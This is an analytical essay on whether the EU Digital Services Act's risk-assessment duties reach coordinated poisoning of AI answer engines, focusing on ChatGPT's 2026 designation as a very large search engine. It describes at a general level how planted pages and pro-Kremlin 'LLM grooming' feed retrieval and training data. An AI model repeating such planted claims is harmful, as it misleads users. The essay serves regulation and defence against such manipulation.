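# Whether platform systemic risk regulation covers manipulation of AI answer engines

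## How answer engines are manipulated, and what the Digital Services Act requires

An answer engine is an AI assistant or search feature that answers questions with text it generates, often after searching the web. Examples include ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews on Google's results page. Much of their material comes from pages that anyone can publish, so people with something to promote, some working for governments and some for businesses, have begun to write pages for these systems to find. In coordinated poisoning, one organiser plants content on many pages or sites so that answer engines repeat it.

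The EU law closest to the problem is the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. It sets duties for online intermediaries such as web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and search engines, with the heaviest duties for services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators finished the text shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT joined the group with the heaviest duties on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Applying the DSA to planted web pages requires knowing how such pages get into an answer and what the law asks of the company that runs the service.

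### From question to answer

When a user asks a question, an answer engine must determine whether to search the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that ChatGPT may start a search based on the question, or the user can select search manually. Without a search, the answer comes only from the large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

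Retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages and gives them to the model as material for its answer, begins with a search. The search may not use the user's own words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the service sometimes works with outside search providers, and when it does, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries. A question about heat pumps for an old house might become separate searches on brands, running costs and subsidies. The system picks some of the resulting pages and adds their text to the question, and the model generates an answer, usually with links to sources.

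In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) stress that the model writes new text in that last step, even when it has good pages to draw on. It can therefore misstate a reliable source, or include a planted claim among accurate ones in the same tone. Links to sources help only partly. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises them to open the source and check.

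Answer engines also depend on the contents of the search index behind them. When Çetin and colleagues compared the main products in 2025, ChatGPT's search feature and Copilot relied on Bing's index, Gemini on Google's, and Grok on posts from the social network X. A planted page that ranks well in one index may thus reach several assistants, and the company that answers to the regulator for an assistant may not control the index it uses.

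### Two ways in

Planted content can enter an answer engine through retrieval, if the page is in the index when someone asks a question, or through training data, if the developer collected the page to build the model. The same false claim may enter both ways, but each calls for a different response from regulators.

The pages an answer engine retrieves can change within hours. A planted page can affect answers once a search provider has indexed it, and it stops affecting them when the provider removes it, ranks it lower or blocks the site. Two people who ask the same question a day apart may therefore get different answers, so an investigator who wants to prove what the service told people on a given date needs a saved copy or the company's logs. If the answer cited the planted page, though, the link identifies it.

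Manipulating training data has a longer-lasting effect. Models learn statistical associations from how words occur together, and according to Çetin and colleagues, the more often an idea appears in the training text, the more likely it is to appear in the output. Deleting a website does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Search engines have had twenty years to develop ways to remove or block bad sites, but the researchers find no equally efficient or final method for trained models. A planted claim persists until the developer retrains the model or adds a correction on top of it.

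Companies can make such corrections quickly, by adjusting the standing instructions that the model receives with every question or by putting a filter in front of it. They can also remove them quickly, and outsiders may not learn why. Around the 2024 European Parliament elections, Microsoft made Copilot refuse election questions. AI Forensics found that Copilot refused 90% of these questions in English but only 28% in German, and three months later the English rate had dropped to about 30%. A regulator who tests a safeguard once, in one language, learns little about how the service treats users elsewhere in the Union.

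A false claim that a language model learned in training usually appears without a link to a source. Models also make factual errors that nobody planted, known as hallucinations, and an outside observer may be unable to tell the two apart. Doing so requires examining what data the developer collected and filtered, perhaps years earlier and before the DSA's strictest duties applied to the service.

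### Who plants the content

Much of the public discussion concerns manipulation by states, especially Russia. LLM grooming is the usual name for coordinated efforts to poison what language models learn or retrieve. EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's project on pro-Kremlin disinformation, describes a shift from persuading readers to flooding the web with millions of low-quality articles for AI systems to scrape. Its main example is the Pravda network, which the French agency Viginum exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network's sites publish in many languages, repackaging claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers for audiences in Ukraine, the United States, several European countries and parts of Africa.

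EUvsDisinfo treats the Pravda network's intention to reach machines as settled, but this is an inference. It cites no instruction or internal document, and a network that republishes on this scale might also be seeking higher search rankings. EUvsDisinfo also blurs the distinction between training and retrieval. It defines grooming as training models to repeat propaganda, yet its main evidence is a test in which chatbots repeated a false story about President Zelenskyy and cited the network's sites. Those citations point to retrieval, where blocking the sites would have helped immediately. Wikipedia articles have also quoted the network as a source, which EUvsDisinfo mentions only briefly. This is harder to address, because a company can block every Pravda site and still pass on the claim from Wikipedia, which it has good reason to trust.

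Commercial promoters come from search engine optimisation, the business of getting clients' pages to the top of search results. It was worth about 74 billion dollars in 2024, by an estimate that Çetin and colleagues cite. Its newer branch, generative engine optimisation, tries to make answer engines mention or favour a client. Much of this work is legitimate, such as writing a clear product page with correct specifications. But deceptive sellers commission supposedly independent reviews, or whole sites that exist to praise one product. Çetin and colleagues see this as a slide from gaming search rankings into data poisoning.

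Practitioners publicly study how answer engines choose sources. According to the blog Chris Lever SEO, ChatGPT sends several variations of a prompt to several search providers, merges the results in a way that favours pages the providers agree on, and cites a short list of those pages. OpenAI's help page describes the rewriting and the outside providers, but the merging rule is an outsider's account and may be wrong or out of date. If it is roughly right, ChatGPT treats agreement between sources as a sign of quality, and people can fake that agreement by coordinating.

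### The layers of the Digital Services Act

The DSA imposes basic duties on every intermediary, further duties on particular kinds of service, and additional duties on very large services, as recital 41 of the adopted text explains (Council of the European Union, 2022). A company whose service falls into several categories must meet the duties of each.

Articles 11 to 15 set out the Act's most basic obligations. Every provider needs a contact point for authorities and another for users, and a legal representative in the EU if it has no establishment there. Its terms must explain in plain language how it restricts content, including by algorithm. It must also report on its content moderation once a year, unless it is a micro or small enterprise.

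Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must also let people report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove or demote something. Under recital 55, a host does not have to give reasons for acting against deceptive high-volume commercial content that someone spreads by manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts. Legislators in 2022 evidently considered mass commercial manipulation, but only as a reason to exempt hosts from this duty. Online platforms, the hosts that also spread users' content to the public, have further duties on complaints, out-of-court disputes, the protection of minors and priority for reports from approved expert bodies.

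The platform rules cover services that publish users' content, so a search engine mostly has only the bottom layer's duties, plus an obligation to report its user numbers, until it reaches the top layer. That layer, Articles 33 to 43, applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national supervisors, confirms that no other intermediaries fall under the rules on risk management. If an assistant counts as a search engine and has 30 million users in the EU, the DSA does not require its provider to check whether anyone is poisoning its answers.

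Under Article 8, no provider has a general obligation to monitor the information it transmits or stores, or to look for illegal activity. The largest services have extra duties concerning how they manage risk, but these do not require them to check every page on the web.

### The yearly cycle for very large services

Four months after the Commission notifies a provider of its designation, a cycle begins that repeats at least once a year.

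| Step | DSA article | What the provider must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 34 | Identify and assess systemic risks in the EU | By the day the duties start, then at least yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
| Mitigation | 35 | Adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Once it has identified them |
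| Audit | 37 | Pay independent auditors to check its compliance | At least yearly |
| Publication | 42 | Release the assessment, the measures, the audit report and its response to the audit | At the latest three months after receiving the audit report |
| Data access | 40 | Open data to supervisors and researchers | On request, throughout the year |

Under the DSA, a systemic risk stems from the design, functioning or use of the service and belongs to one of four groups in Article 34(1). These are the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection and freedom of information; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. Article 34(2) also requires the provider to analyse how intentional manipulation of its service affects these risks,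 including through inauthentic use or automated exploitation. This is the obvious provision to apply to coordinated poisoning, but whether it applies is arguable because a poisoner usually alters only other people's websites, not the service itself.

The risk assessment timetable suits slow risks better than fast ones. Article 34 requires an extra assessment when a provider changes its own product, but not when attackers change their tactics. A manipulation campaign could therefore start and finish between scheduled assessments, unless existing measures catch it. Article 35 lists eleven kinds of measure, including testing and adapting algorithms and giving users more information, and lets the provider choose which are suitable.

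The audit covers all the due diligence duties in Chapter III of the DSA and any commitments the company has made under codes of conduct. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company must respond within a month by either adopting the auditor's recommendations or justifying its refusal and explaining what it has done instead.

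Supervisors receive each document when it is completed, but the public must wait until after the audit. If ChatGPT's first audit report took a full year from the start of the duties, OpenAI could lawfully withhold its first risk assessment from the public until about spring 2028. It could then remove passages that would expose confidential information or weaken the security of the service, which might include a description of how it detects planted pages. Under Article 40, vetted researchers, whom a national authority has approved for a specific project, can obtain non-public data, and others who meet a shorter list of conditions can use data that is already public on the service.

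### Who supervises

Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties that apply only to very large services, including the risk duties. It shares enforcement of these services' other duties with the member state where the provider has its main establishment, which can act only if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. For OpenAI this is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Although it cannot enforce the risk duties, the Irish regulator receives the company's reports, can demand data from it and makes the final decision on which researchers get vetted status.

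The Commission charges very large services a yearly fee for this supervision. Article 43 caps the fee at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide annual net income, so a company that makes no profit pays little.

Once a year the European Board for Digital Services and the Commission also report on the most prominent systemic risks across very large services. The second report, from 1 July 2026, draws on the published risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines for the year to mid-February 2026, so it predates ChatGPT's designation. It lists generative AI features as a risk factor, mainly in connection with minors. It describes what providers do about the risks they find but does not endorse any of these measures as good practice, and the Board adds that nothing in the report is guidance on compliance. OpenAI therefore has to write its first assessment without an example that the Board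 has endorsed.

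## Deciding whether an assistant is a very large search engine

The yearly cycle of risk assessment, mitigation and audit starts only when the Commission designates a service. Designation depends on the type of service and its number of EU users. The Commission has applied this test to one chatbot, ChatGPT, and has published the outcome but not the decision that explains it. Providers of other assistants have to work out whether they could be designated from the Act, a recital in a different law and two sentences of a press statement.

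### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language. The query can be on any subject and take the form of a keyword, a voice request, a phrase or "other input". The service must return "results in any format" with information related to the request. A chatbot prompt easily counts as input, whether the user types it, speaks it or uploads a photograph.

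The words "any subject" and "all websites" in the DSA's definition separate general search from specialised tools. A bank's support chatbot that looks things up in the bank's own help pages is not a search engine under the DSA, and neither is a legal assistant that searches only a database of judgments. ChatGPT can search the open web but not all of it, because it leaves out sites whose owners opt out and depends on what outside providers have indexed. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) reply in *Between search and platform* that no search engine covers everything. They cite an estimate that Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and site owners can opt out of Google and ChatGPT by the same technical means. The words "in principle" in the definition leave room for such gaps.

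Under this part of the definition, an assistant that blocks known propaganda sites is still a search engine because it searches the rest of the web, but one that reads only a list of approved publishers probably is not. Restricting an assistant to such a list would make coordinated poisoning through planted pages much harder, but would probably also take the assistant out of the DSA's definition.

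It is less obvious that a ChatGPT user enters a query "in order to" search, since many users just want an answer and the system decides whether to look on the web. But Article 3(j) concerns what the service allows people to do, and ChatGPT users can select search themselves. They can also make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine (Lorente and Gardhouse). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes a growing habit of searching the web through chatbots, which reduces visits to the sites themselves.

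Before the designation, the main legal question was whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links returns "results" at all. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an essay on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argued that it does. Nothing in Article 3(j) requires links, and the essay favours a functional reading, based on what a service does for its users and not on how it is built. It cites the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X, where the Commission took a functional approach to the word "provider". That is a different term, so the precedent shows only how the Commission tends to interpret the Act. No court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI when the essay appeared. A simpler argument is that Google and Bing are still considered search engines even though they now place generated summaries above their links.

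The essay wrongly makes designation depend on whether a service poses systemic risks. Article 33 contains no such condition. The Commission must designate a search engine that reaches the threshold even if it is harmless, and heavy poisoning is not a ground for designating a smaller one.

### Recital 119 of the AI Act

Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, calls for a "technology-neutral" reading of the DSA and accepts that AI systems may be intermediary services or parts of them. Its example is an online chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". This closely describes a searching assistant and largely answers the objection about links.

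The recital has limited legal weight, however. Recitals explain a law but are not binding on their own, and this one comments on a regulation adopted two years earlier. A court may consider it but need not follow it. It also applies only "to the extent that" the chatbot searches, so it gives little help with answers that involve no search. Its technical description is also imprecise, since retrieval gives the model text to work from without changing what the model has learned.

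### Whether an answer engine is an intermediary

The hardest part of the definition is the requirement that a search engine be an "intermediary service", the only kind of service the DSA covers under Article 2(2). Article 3(g) lists three types of intermediary service, and search engines are not among them. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, transmits information. A caching service stores it briefly to speed up transmission, and a hosting service stores it at a user's request. All three handle information that somebody else provided.

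Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research considers the designation reasonable but thinks some of the Act's provisions fit poorly. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), he notes that legislators designed the DSA for services that distribute third-party content. Ordinary search engines were already a special case, and chatbots are even more of one because they also create content.

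The governments in the Council of the European Union wanted to give search engines their own category, with the liability protection that caching services have, but the proposal was dropped during the negotiations. Recital 28 of the text the Council finally adopted mentions search engines among the services that can benefit from the liability exemptions "to the extent that" they qualify as one of the three types. Recital 29 leaves the type to a case-by-case assessment of what the service technically does.

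Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines are hosting services, but neither of their reasons is strong. The first is that search engines store queries to improve and personalise results and to target advertising, though someone who types a query wants an answer and the storage is incidental. The second is that the Act often treats search engines together with online platforms, which are hosts by definition. But the Act's need to name search engines beside platforms may equally suggest that they are something different. Legislators more likely left the matter open.

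A further question is whether a chatbot can be a host. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that a generative model cannot be one because the model, rather than the user, produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also relied on a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a host can lose its status if it gives up its neutral position, for instance by promoting its users' content. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that these arguments overlook the material users provide. Users write prompts, which ChatGPT stores in the conversation history. They also build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, which they can publish in a directory called the GPT Store. Lorente and Gardhouse would therefore classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and an online platform.

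The Commission also calls ChatGPT a hybrid but has designated it only as a search engine. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the platform label would have implied that the model's output is other people's content, for which its maker is protected from liability. The Commission itself has not explained its choice.

If OpenAI argued that a search engine is not an intermediary because it fits none of the three types of intermediary service, the same argument would apply to Google Search and Bing, which have been on the Commission's list since April 2023. The Act's rules on very large search engines would then apply to nothing, which a court would be reluctant to accept. The argument about a chatbot's own text is more serious, but it applies mainly to answers written without a search.

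How ChatGPT is classified makes little difference to coordinated poisoning, because the risk duties expressly cover search engines and so apply whichever type is right. If ChatGPT is also a host, OpenAI has the duties of a hosting service too, but the hosting argument covers what users type and upload, not a planted page on someone else's website.

### How ChatGPT came to be designated

Every provider of an online search engine must publish its average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. OpenAI has done so for ChatGPT search, and the figures rose quickly.

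| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | Well below the threshold |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 million below it |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | The Commission starts its assessment |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | Designation follows on 31 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | The extra duties begin by January 2027 |

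The two earliest figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page that refers to "our online search features". OpenAI thus applied the search engine rules to itself before the Commission took any decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that both the company and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general search engine duties since 2024. It was unclear whether the Commission would also apply the heavier ones.

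OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called designation hypothetical because ChatGPT was not a search service in the strict sense. On 10 April 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that officials were assessing the numbers, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Later that month OpenAI reported about 159 million users, and the Commission was still undecided, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026).

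In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website on request. The source said the conclusion would have been different for an assistant inside a social network, such as Grok on X. Stan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* that, as of 30 July, the designation was expected within weeks.

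The statement of 31 August describes ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes from this that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The reasoning follows recital 119 in substance, treating the ability to search as enough even if the service also does much else.

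The extra duties start in January 2027, more than fourteen months after OpenAI first reported user numbers above the threshold. The Commission took ten of those months to decide, and the Act gives OpenAI the other four to prepare. Until the duties start, OpenAI doesn't have to assess the risk that people plant web pages to manipulate ChatGPT's answers, even though the service has over 100 million EU users.

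The entry for ChatGPT on the European Commission's list of very large services still reads "decision not yet available" in the version of 6 November 2026. Publication could take a long time, since the list carries the same note for the shopping platform Temu, designated in May 2024, and for Pornhub, designated in December 2023. Until the Commission publishes the text, outsiders cannot see how it dealt with the intermediary question or which parts of ChatGPT it examined.

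As of early December 2026, OpenAI was not publicly known to have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The deadline, two months from notification plus ten days under the court's rules, passed around 10 November. The court announces new cases with some delay, so a filing made near the deadline could still come to light. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their own designations in court, and the General Court dismissed Amazon's action on 19 November 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025). Both cases concerned designations as online platforms, so they do not affect the definition of a search engine in Article 3(j).

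### Counting the users

For a search engine, Article 3(q) counts only people who have submitted a query and have seen information "indexed and presented on its online interface". The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), which is non-binding guidance, confirms this. Owners of the indexed websites do not count. Under recital 77, a provider should where possible count a person once even if they use both the app and the website. It may leave out bots if it can do so without tracking people.

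If an assistant had 60 million monthly users in the EU and 40% of them used its search function, its count would be 0.40 × 60 million = 24 million, which is 21 million below the 45 million threshold. It would reach the threshold only if at least 75% of those users searched.

The share of users who search can be much higher than the share of questions that lead to a search, because one search a month is enough to count a user. Suppose each of the 60 million people asks 20 questions a month and each question has a 5% chance of triggering a search. The share of users who see at least one search is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which is 38.5 million people. If the developer changes the system so that 10% of questions trigger a search, the share rises to about 88% and the count to 52.7 million, which puts the assistant over the threshold with no new users. People differ in how many questions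 they ask, which lowers both figures somewhat, but a developer can still change its count substantially by making the system search more or less readily.

Lorente and Gardhouse would avoid this by counting everyone. In their view, all ChatGPT users should count towards the threshold because ChatGPT itself decides when to search, which would give the invented assistant 60 million. They would also count users of a version with no web access, arguing that a trained model stores knowledge in a way that resembles an index. The text supports them less than they suggest, because they quote Article 3(q) as covering information "indexed or presented", whereas the adopted version has "and". An answer from the model's memory might qualify under "or", because the service presents it, but "and" requires the information to come from an index as well, so a person who has only received answers from memory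 does not easily fit the definition.

Under the Commission's guidance, every visitor counts where a shop offers its own goods and those of other traders on the same interface, because anyone who opens the site will also see the third-party offers. Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users in retail and only 26.8 million for third-party content, and the Commission lists it as a very large platform. By analogy, everyone who opens ChatGPT might count, but the guidance concerns platforms, where seeing the content is enough. Search engine users must also submit a query, and someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a cover letter has seen nothing from an index.

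The dispute makes no practical difference for ChatGPT, because its search users alone exceed the threshold several times over. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the 159.1 million as only part of its EU user base, but give no total. It is probably a large part, since Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that 46% of ChatGPT queries involve a search. The counting method will matter for the next assistant, whose figures may be close to the threshold.

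Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the Commission request more data or use any other information available to it instead of relying on the provider's figure, in which case the provider has ten working days to comment before the decision. The Commission can still designate a provider that publishes nothing. It may also set a binding counting method, which could settle how to treat assistants that search only sometimes. Current figures are hard to compare between companies. Google warns that its counts overstate the number of people, because someone with several accounts or devices is counted more than once.

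Leaving the list is slower than joining it. The Commission does not have to end a designation until the service has spent a full year below the threshold, and the duties continue for four more months. A provider that made its assistant search less often to escape designation would have to keep doing so for well over a year.

### Where current products stand

The list of 6 November contains three search engines: Google Search with 364 million users, ChatGPT with 159.1 million and Bing with 119 million. Other answer engines either belong to a service on the list or have no extra duties yet.

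| Product | Position on 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews in Google Search | Part of a search engine on the list since April 2023 |
| Copilot answers in Bing | Part of a search engine on the list since April 2023 |
| ChatGPT | On the list since 31 August 2026, duties from January 2027 |
| Grok inside X | Part of a platform on the list since April 2023 |
| Gemini app, separate Copilot app | Not on the list |
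| Perplexity, Claude | Not on the list |

AI features inside a designated search engine do not need a separate designation. Google must already include its AI Overviews when it assesses the risks of Google Search, and Microsoft must do the same for generated answers in Bing. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, also treats the summaries as part of the service. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it is using its access as a vetted researcher to examine whether AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. The risk duties may therefore already cover a planted page when Google's summary repeats it, although they do not yet apply to ChatGPT.

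Grok is covered by the DSA through X, a very large platform. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026, so an assistant can come under supervision without anyone deciding whether it is a search engine.

The Gemini app is harder to classify. It searches the web through Google's index and would probably meet the definition for the same reasons as ChatGPT. But recital 77 calls for a separate user count for each service, and the Act has no clear rule for telling one service from another. If Gemini is another way to use Google Search, the existing designation covers it and its users belong in Google Search's count. If it is a separate service, it needs 45 million search users and its own designation decision. Microsoft's Copilot raises the same problem, because the Commission's list includes Bing without specifying which Copilot products belong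 to it.

An assistant's absence from the list does not prove that it has fewer than 45 million search users. Its provider may count differently or deny that it runs a search engine, or the Commission may still be deciding, as it was with ChatGPT for ten months. Smaller search engines do publish their numbers. Brave's *EU Digital Services Act*, for example, gives an estimate for Brave Search. The best-documented case of an assistant below the threshold is ChatGPT, which was at 41.3 million in March 2025 and averaged almost three times that over the next six months.

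Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate other services that reach the threshold. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises providers of retrieval or recommendation features with a substantial EU user base to expect designation eventually and start assessing their risks now. That is sound advice for a service growing as fast as ChatGPT did, but an assistant that seldom searches could have a very large audience and never qualify.

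## Deciding which answers the duties reach

OpenAI reached the threshold based on the number of people who use ChatGPT to search, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. For example, a student may ask for help with an essay, or someone may ask a factual question that the model answers from its training. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of its service, and how much it must do depends on whether the service the Commission designated includes such answers.

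Members of the European Parliament from several parties asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*). Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the Commission later acted on the user numbers of ChatGPT search but designated simply "ChatGPT". He considers it open whether the DSA will apply only to the search-like features or to all of ChatGPT.

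### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the risk duties apply only when ChatGPT searches the web. According to The Next Web, Politico's Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck reported that the designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. In The Next Web's example, the DSA should cover the answer when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local race, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for in which false claims come up.

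The line would fall between single answers, often within one conversation, rather than between subjects as in the example. ChatGPT may well look up party programmes while discussing how to vote, and it may name the candidates in a famous race from memory. Suppose a user asks about a candidate's record, and ChatGPT searches and repeats a claim from a planted page. The user then asks whether the candidate can be trusted, and ChatGPT replies without a new search, relying on what it has just written. Applied strictly, the narrow reading covers only the first answer, although both depend on the same page.

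Sound legal arguments support the narrow reading. The Act applies only to intermediary services, and a model that answers from memory is not passing on anyone else's page. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part online platform and part something closer to a publisher of its own content. The Next Web adds that no existing category covers the publishing part.

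Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, would apply the duties even more narrowly. Ten months before the designation, he told Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that regulators would need to separate tools that only assist a search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even when the answers start from a search. This distinction would exempt nearly all of ChatGPT from the rules. It is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a search engine, which accepts results in any format, and the Commission evidently did not adopt it.

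Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that 46% of ChatGPT queries involve a search. If that is right, the narrow reading leaves out the other 54%. Many of those are requests to translate or rewrite something, where a planted claim has little chance to appear, so the narrow reading probably leaves out less coordinated poisoning than the 54% suggests. But OpenAI would largely control which answers the duties cover, because its software usually decides when to search.

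### The wide reading

Vermeulen and Lemoine read the designation more broadly, arguing that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They can only infer this from the announcement because the decision is unpublished, but the announcement gives them some support. In it, the Commission wrote that ChatGPT itself qualifies as a search engine, and that the Commission gains powers to assess the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". The technology commentator Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, likewise concludes that the user numbers came from search but the Commission designated the whole service.

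Vermeulen and Lemoine also suggest that, even if the designated service is only the search function, the duties could reach the chat function as a related system. Article 34(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires providers to assess the risks created by their service and "its related systems, including algorithmic systems".

The Act does not define the phrase. The most familiar examples are the systems that recommend posts or select advertisements, which shape what people see but are not services themselves. The language model that writes ChatGPT's search answers easily fits this pattern, since ChatGPT search could not answer without it. The Commission hinted at this in October 2025, when it told Jahangir that a large language model could be in scope if a provider integrates it into a designated service.

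The chat function as a whole is harder to fit within the duties, because a search engine can work without one. The component that decides whether to search fits better. When it doesn't search for a question about a medicine or an election candidate, the user gets an unsourced answer from the model's memory, even though a search might have found a correction. A regulator could treat this as a risk from the way the search service functions. Under that argument, the duties would cover factual answers that ChatGPT should have checked, but not a conversation about someone's loneliness.

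OpenAI's best reply to the wide reading is Article 2(2), which keeps services that are not intermediaries outside the Act. If conversation is a separate service of that kind, a phrase about related systems can hardly bring it under the Act. Whether the duties reach the chat function therefore depends mainly on the lawmakers' question of whether chat and search are one service or two. That question matters much less for the model, because the search function uses it regardless of its other uses.

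### What Snapchat and WhatsApp suggest

The Commission has designated products with mixed functions before. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. They mention this as a precedent for naming a whole product when only one part qualifies. However, the example favours the narrow reading of the duties' reach, because messaging was left out. Similarly, Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight* reports that the rules for very large services apply to WhatsApp's public channels and not to its private messages.

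These precedents depend on the definition of an online platform, which requires it to disseminate information to the public. Recital 14 explains this as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, so a message to a friend does not count. The definition of a search engine has no such requirement, and each search result goes only to the person who asked. The technical separation is also clearer on Snapchat, where a private message reaches a friend without a ranking system having to choose it. In ChatGPT, a model writes the answer whether or not a search comes first, so any falsehood it learned in training can affect both kinds of answer.

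If the Commission follows the Snapchat precedent, it will still have to decide what counts as the search part of ChatGPT. If that part includes the model, OpenAI's risk assessment would have to cover much of the training process.

### Memory as a kind of search

Lorente and Gardhouse reason differently about answers given without a search. They argue that these answers serve the same purpose as search results, so ChatGPT could count as a search engine even with its web access switched off. Training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A user can then ask the model almost any question and get information that was once online.

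Lorente and Gardhouse support the comparison with a 2024 study by Hernandez and colleagues. It found that, for many factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, a simple linear operation on a model's internal state can approximate how the model recovers the answer. Lorente and Gardhouse see this as something like a lookup in an index. They argue that excluding the model because it stores information differently would put form over substance.

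The difficulty is the word "indexed" in the user-counting rule of Article 3(q), which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* reproduces. Lorente and Gardhouse describe traditional indexing as collecting, organising and storing website content in a structured database so that a search engine can find it quickly. The operator can trace each entry to its page, update it when the page changes, and delete it if the page turns out to be propaganda. A trained model has no such entries, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that its knowledge can no longer be attributed to specific sources. The finding by Hernandez and colleagues concerns how a model recovers a fact, and it does not make that fact a record of a web page.

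Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the word may be a problem for ChatGPT without web access, and their flexible reading of it is strained. An assistant that never searches probably falls outside the search engine rules.

Article 3(q), however, only determines who counts towards the 45 million. It does not limit what a provider must assess after designation. Article 34 refers to the service and its related systems, with no mention of indexed information. Google's autocomplete suggestions, for example, appear before any results, yet they are plainly part of how Google Search works, and Lorente and Gardhouse list autocomplete among the search features that can reinforce bias. The word "indexed" is therefore a good argument against designating an offline chatbot, but a weak one for leaving the answers ChatGPT gives from memory out of OpenAI's risk assessment.

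### Four routes for one planted claim

Suppose a heat pump manufacturer has used dozens of websites to spread the false claim that a rival's units fail in frost. The claim can reach a shopper in four ways, and the readings differ mainly on one of them.

| How the claim reaches the user | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Memory counts as search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT fetches a planted page and repeats it | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
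| The model learned the claim in training and repeats it without a search | Duties do not apply | Duties probably apply | Duties apply |
| The model learned the claim, which affects how it treats the pages it fetches | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| The answer comes through another company's product | Depends on who provides the service | Depends on who provides the service | Depends on who provides the service |

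Under all three readings, OpenAI's duties cover an answer based on a planted page fetched live. This holds even if the page came from another company's index, because OpenAI's software picked the page from the results and its model wrote the answer.

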